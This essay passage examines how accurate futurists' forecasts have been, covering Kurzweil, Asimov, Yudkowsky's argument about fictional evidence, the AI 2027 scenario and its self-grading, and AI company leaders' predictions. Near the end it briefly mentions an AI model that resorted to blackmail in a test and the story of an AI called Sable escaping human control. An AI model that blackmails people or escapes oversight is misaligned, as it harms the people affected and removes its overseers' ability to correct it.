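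For comparison, Luu looked at some people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and Bryan Caplan, the economist who had criticized Tetlock's choice of questions, had won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu chose these people from memory, already knowing that they had done well, so their records can't show how common good forecasting is. Few people would buy a book of predictions like Caplan's for the excitement. He wins mostly by betting against other people's rash claims, and Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until it's nearly certain.

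*Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Luu's post as an answer to a more favorable review, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was bad enough to dismiss long-range forecasts about AI. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people knew them for entertaining stories, so he wasn't selecting for accuracy. A consultancy, Arb Research, searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their stories. It scored each prediction for correctness and, on a five-point scale, for difficulty. Among predictions for at least thirty years ahead, Karnofsky found that Asimov and Clarke had got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

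He thought Asimov's hits were impressive and Heinlein's were mostly obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein had also predicted in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it. One commenter on Karnofsky's post also objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years.

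Differences in how reviewers treat detail probably explain some of the gap between Luu's figures and the more favorable ones. If each of Kurzweil's predictions had three independent parts, each with an even chance of coming true, a reviewer who scored the parts separately would give him 50%, and one who required all three to be right would give him 12.5%. One reader who scored Kurzweil the second way gave him 10% to 20%, and expected that scoring sentence by sentence would have produced a higher figure. Scoring the parts suits someone who wants to know which technologies are coming, but anybody planning for the world the futurist describes needs every part to be right.

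Scoring is also a matter of opinion. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract some of Asimov's predictions and rescore them under nearly the same rules. It gave the same mark as Arb in 7 cases out of 10. Forecasters who grade themselves give the highest marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who admired Kurzweil's review reports rating 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct, almost the same total as Kurzweil's.

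*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on wide reading and no formal scoring, suggests a pattern that would reconcile much of this. Futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what will become technically possible. They tend to expect it too soon, and like everyone else they are poor at foreseeing its social effects or which products people will buy. Kurzweil's 6 out of 7 and 5 out of 24 fit this pattern well. Readers most enjoy predictions about social effects and products, because these make a picture of the future vivid, but futurists know least about them.

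### Arguing from films and novels

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* is partly a story, in which Kurzweil talks with Molly, an invented woman who describes her life over the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues write, "A story is neither a prediction nor evidence", but they thought a reader could extract claims from it and test them, such as the claim that people will see feelings in machines quite unlike themselves.

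Yudkowsky had made the first half of this point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay published on 16 October 2007, six months after the post on consumable predictions. According to LessWrong, he had used the phrase since a talk in 2003. It means drawing conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story. He encountered this constantly, because people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time when advanced AI came up.

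Yudkowsky argues that stories are bad forecasts, even when the writer is knowledgeable and careful, because a story can't express a probability distribution. His example is a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody could read a whole novel written this way. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose one weapon, one sequence of events and one color for the heroine's earrings. One reader objected that a writer could roll dice to decide what happens. The reply was that the reader of a forecast needs to see the probabilities themselves, and a story written by rolling dice would still show only one outcome.

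People sometimes use films as evidence, even though hardly anyone believes them in the ordinary sense. In *The Terminator*, the machines start a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, but the audience didn't take shelter that day. When Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that somebody built a very smart AI, they would answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They were treating the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on some other planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. When somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much smarter, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

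A film can also mislead people about which possibilities to consider. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and someone who tries to answer has already accepted that these are the possibilities. Yudkowsky explains the mistake by measuring evidence in bits, each of which doubles a proposition's odds. A proposition might be so specific that it needs 100 bits to reach even odds. After 98 bits, its odds are 1 to 4. Seven more bits multiply the odds by 128 and bring them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the proposition from the alternatives, and very little to settle whether it is true. People who begin by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have skipped the first 98 bits. Seven bits of good evidence would leave them at odds of 1 to 2⁹³, even though the question feels like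 a toss-up.

The April post is about the producer, who is rewarded for pleasing an audience, while the essay is about the audience, who draw conclusions from something that pleased them. Entertainment distorts the two separately, so readers can learn the wrong lesson from a novel even if the novelist never claimed to predict anything and did nothing wrong. Scoring track records might discipline a futurist, but it can't correct the lessons viewers take from *The Matrix*, because the film makes no forecast.

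Yudkowsky's evidence that audiences reason this way comes from his own conversations. He also mentions experiments in which a glimpse of a single word shifted people's probability estimates, and asks how much more a two-hour film might do. That is a guess, since he cites no study comparing people's beliefs before and after they watched a film. A reader cited American public radio reporting that the television series *24* was influencing how military interrogators worked and how readily civilians accepted torture. If so, a story changed people's behavior, though news reports can't easily separate the effect of the series from that of the events that made it popular.

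Several readers defended fiction as a source of possibilities. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present "in silver jumpsuits wearing jetpacks", because they haven't come across a hundred other versions. Another reader drew a lesson from Asimov's robots, which may not allow a human to come to harm through inaction. Since people harm themselves by rock-climbing and eating ice cream, robots that obeyed this rule literally would have to lock everybody in padded cells. This seems a good use of a story, because the argument depends only on what the rule says, and anyone can check it without believing in the robots.

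It is less clear how often stories supply ideas this useful. One reader who collected science fiction about enhanced intelligence was surprised by how few helpful ideas it contained. The same reader once gave a talk on whether self-replicating machines might be destroying civilizations across the galaxy, a possibility familiar from Fred Saberhagen's novels. Some listeners didn't take the question seriously, apparently because it reminded them of science fiction.

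## Popular forecasts about AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, usually about twenty years ahead. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates resembled both those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala asked whether such forecasts were "light entertainment". Twenty years would suit an entertainer because listeners can expect to live to see the event, but nobody will check the forecast for a long time. An honest person with no idea might also guess twenty years. The data did not support a more cynical theory, that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

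### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has a much closer date. Published on 3 April 2025, it tells the next few years as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before and founded a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander is a popular blogger. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents, each better at AI research than the last, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far more capable than any human, by the end of the year. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

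The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They chose a single concrete story because claims about the future are often too vague to argue with, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which he thinks are valuable even if any particular one is unlikely. So the authors knew about the conjunction rule and accepted a lower chance of being right.

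The story drew on a numerical model that estimated when an AI would code better than the best human engineers. The model extrapolated time horizons, the AI evaluation group METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. Its median estimate was December 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030, but the story sets this in March 2027. Lifland and his coauthors explain that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. Suppose somebody gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to half until 2029.

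*AI 2027* has the earlier date in its title, and its authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to clear up misunderstandings about it. A story called *AI 2029 or Later* would have summarized their beliefs better but been much less exciting, which fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well.

Some people dismiss AI 2027 as science fiction. *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, in the trade publication eWeek, refers in passing to "2027 science-fiction predictions." The label fits the form, and readers may well treat OpenBrain as evidence in the way Yudkowsky's acquaintances treated *The Terminator*. But AI 2027 also gives a revenue figure for the following year, which fiction doesn't usually do. Kokotajlo had also written an earlier forecast, a year-by-year account in 2021 of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who missed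 the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027 and not a neutral judge, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 piece appeared.

### Scoring the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number in their own AI 2027 story with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June.

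The 65% depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the predictions were averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. METR's time horizons were growing at either 66% or 104% of the predicted speed, depending on whether they are compared with the originally published graph, which contained an error, or with the corrected model.

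They judged most of the story's qualitative claims to be on track, but admitted that some were easy. A long passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Their clearest miss was giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, when the real lead was more like zero to two months. One reader gave them a B or B- for a line about companies updating their models "frequently", because they never said how often.

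In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. They graded the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as mostly wrong because the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the story predicted. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it, which is a good reason to choose the measure carefully beforehand.

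The authors' own dates moved later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code, was late 2029. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, which were close to Lifland's and later than Kokotajlo's. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

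The August update shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. One of its methods uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give about 44 months and a date in 2030.

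On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its forecasts because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. By their calculation, this puts events five months ahead of the story. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and near the bottom of that range most of the five months would probably disappear. The update was published in a hurry and warns that its modeling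 might contain errors.

METR's measurements of time horizons are a useful check on the story. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models can now complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This growth is extremely fast, but it seems slower than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that progress at the story's speed would mean a horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, at the harder standard of an 80% success rate. At METR's doubling rate, even going from 27 hours to 120 would take nearly eight months. The real gap may be smaller, because METR's newest tasks are harder than its old ones and companies have better models that they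 haven't released. Still, AI could be well behind the story on this measure even if it is five months ahead on another.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't fit these authors, who haven't forgotten their forecasts and whose grade of 65% is much less flattering than the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. It may fit their readers better. On the authors' blog, the November post announcing that 2027 was back had 209 likes, while the February grading had 148 and the August update had 118. This is very slight evidence, since the November news would also matter more if it were true.

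### What company leaders predict

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, marked this as false "in the relevant sense" for September. Readers argued about what the relevant sense was. Counting every line of code would be pointless, since a simple script can write millions. One reader thought Amodei had meant something like 90% of economically useful code, and that he was probably wrong, though perhaps not by much. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his prediction looks more early than wrong.

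Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which jessicata marked as mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. This is much closer to the Friedman Unit than anything in *AI 2027*, because Musk extended the deadline by a year, and sounded more certain, before the first deadline had passed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful in October 2025, when he called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and said the company might completely fail to reach it.

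Most of the short-term predictions jessicata graded overestimated AI. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached almost the opposite conclusion after scoring different groups against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

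Both may be right. jessicata points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so a collection of quotable forecasts will lean that way. Todd's groups include many people whose forecasts nobody would quote. If both are right, the forecasts that reached the public were too exciting and the typical forecast was too dull, and over those 18 months the exciting ones were closer to the truth. This is a problem for anyone who uses Yudkowsky's argument to discount a forecast because it is exciting.

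Forecasts by company leaders also do more than entertain. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation was about 25 times its annualized revenue, and investors pay that much only if they expect the company to become far more important. A bold forecast can also help to recruit engineers, and it gives the forecaster influence over politicians who want to know what is coming. Frightening forecasts can work as well as hopeful ones, since a government that believes them will want to talk to the people building the technology. These benefits don't depend on anyone enjoying the forecast, but they do come before the predicted date, as Yudkowsky said. Unlike Friedman writing about Iraq, company leaders know about unreleased models and can spend billions of dollars to make their forecasts come true.

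### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He also remembers owning a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it, a clear example of enjoying a prediction in the present. The AI colleagues he teased in 2007 were making similar forecasts at the time.

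By 2021 Yudkowsky was refusing to name a year. He wrote that naming years harms one's thinking and that timing a new technology is almost impossible until it is about two years away, if then. He conceded that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. He argued that anyone whose model was good enough to produce a date decades away should be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. *AI 2027* at least attempts such predictions. Yudkowsky has mostly not made them, which protects him from embarrassment over dates but leaves readers with less to check.

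Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected the early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that people shouldn't trust his estimates more than those of other thoughtful people who have studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's later examples include a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing a program that would improve itself and transform the world. AI has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel admitted that he had "cherry-picked" the examples and expected that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full survey.

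Some readers thought it unfair to use the old forecasts, since Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel had anticipated this objection, arguing that twenty isn't all that young and that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the current one about AI. Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had apparently never taken this record into account in public. This is slightly overstated, because Yudkowsky had brought up his 1999 dates in 2021, though mostly to explain why people shouldn't hold them against him.

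The most substantial reply came from another AI researcher, who thought that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone with new ideas. Yudkowsky had taken AI risk seriously long before most people, and the researcher thought finding the right questions matters more than attaching the right probabilities to them. A third commenter objected that the probabilities matter a great deal to anyone spending money. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in only one case out of 10,000, but at 50% it does so in half. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel later conceded that the post hadn't done enough to show how much weight people should give Yudkowsky overall.

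In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes human control. They present the story as one way AI could cause human extinction, and they predict only that outcome. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's writing on burdensome details. It is less consistent with his warning about fictional evidence, because readers may find extinction easier to believe in after finishing the story, even though it is invented.

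Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, attacked the book for this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that nearly every chapter is a story or starts with one. The chapter with the main argument contains about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real AI. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs trained by current methods will have alien motives. In an online appendix, they list real cases they think fit, such as an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is very human behavior. They also argue that companies have made AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, and that a theory that makes no predictions about today's AI can't be tested until it is too late.

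When a user reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers thought it called for the wrong kind of evidence. One reader argued that some dangerous behavior won't appear until AI is very capable, so a logical argument may be the only warning. The same reader added that when researchers do produce such behavior in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. Another reader thought the dispute about alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too.

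These replies show that a theory can be worth acting on before anyone can test it, but they don't make this one easier to test. Both sides say the same blackmail case fits their view. The case would have been much better evidence if either side had published a prediction about such tests beforehand.

### Why a forecast sells and whether it is true

Knowing who holds a belief, and what they get out of it, doesn't show what will happen. The book shouldn't be dismissed because frightening stories sell, or the essay because the people who wrote it run an AI company. Scott Alexander objected to this kind of reasoning in 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He was answering a *Boston Review* article that sorted futurists into four groups and described their sex, race, wealth and supposed insecurities. Alexander complained that the article never discussed whether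 any of their predictions were true.

His example of how not to think about the future is Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who published a novel in 1733 about letters sent back in time from the twentieth century. Madden's version of 1999 has no new technology, and the letters mostly explain how bad Catholics are. Yudkowsky could have used the same example, since Madden's readers were plainly buying a book that agreed with them about a quarrel of their own time.

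Alexander's objection also applies to Yudkowsky's 2007 argument. Showing that people buy AI forecasts for the thrill doesn't refute any of them, and, as the earlier calculation suggested, it should usually change a reader's estimate very little. But motives do matter when a reader can't follow the reasoning and has to trust the forecaster. Few people can check Amodei's view of unreleased models, so it is sensible for them to ask what he gains by being believed and how his earlier forecasts turned out.

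Readers can check a forecast only if it has a date and resolution criteria, meaning a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. The Sable story has no date. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had a date but no such rule, so his readers were still arguing about it after the deadline.

A hit rate means little without the probabilities assigned to the forecasts. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, or 48% fully right. That would be excellent calibration if every forecast had been given a 50% chance, and terrible calibration if each had been given 90%.

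Finally, somebody has to publish the forecasters' scores, including the bad ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares numerical forecasts from a survey with the actual results. The forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Errors in both directions are hard to turn into a good story, but a reader can learn from them.
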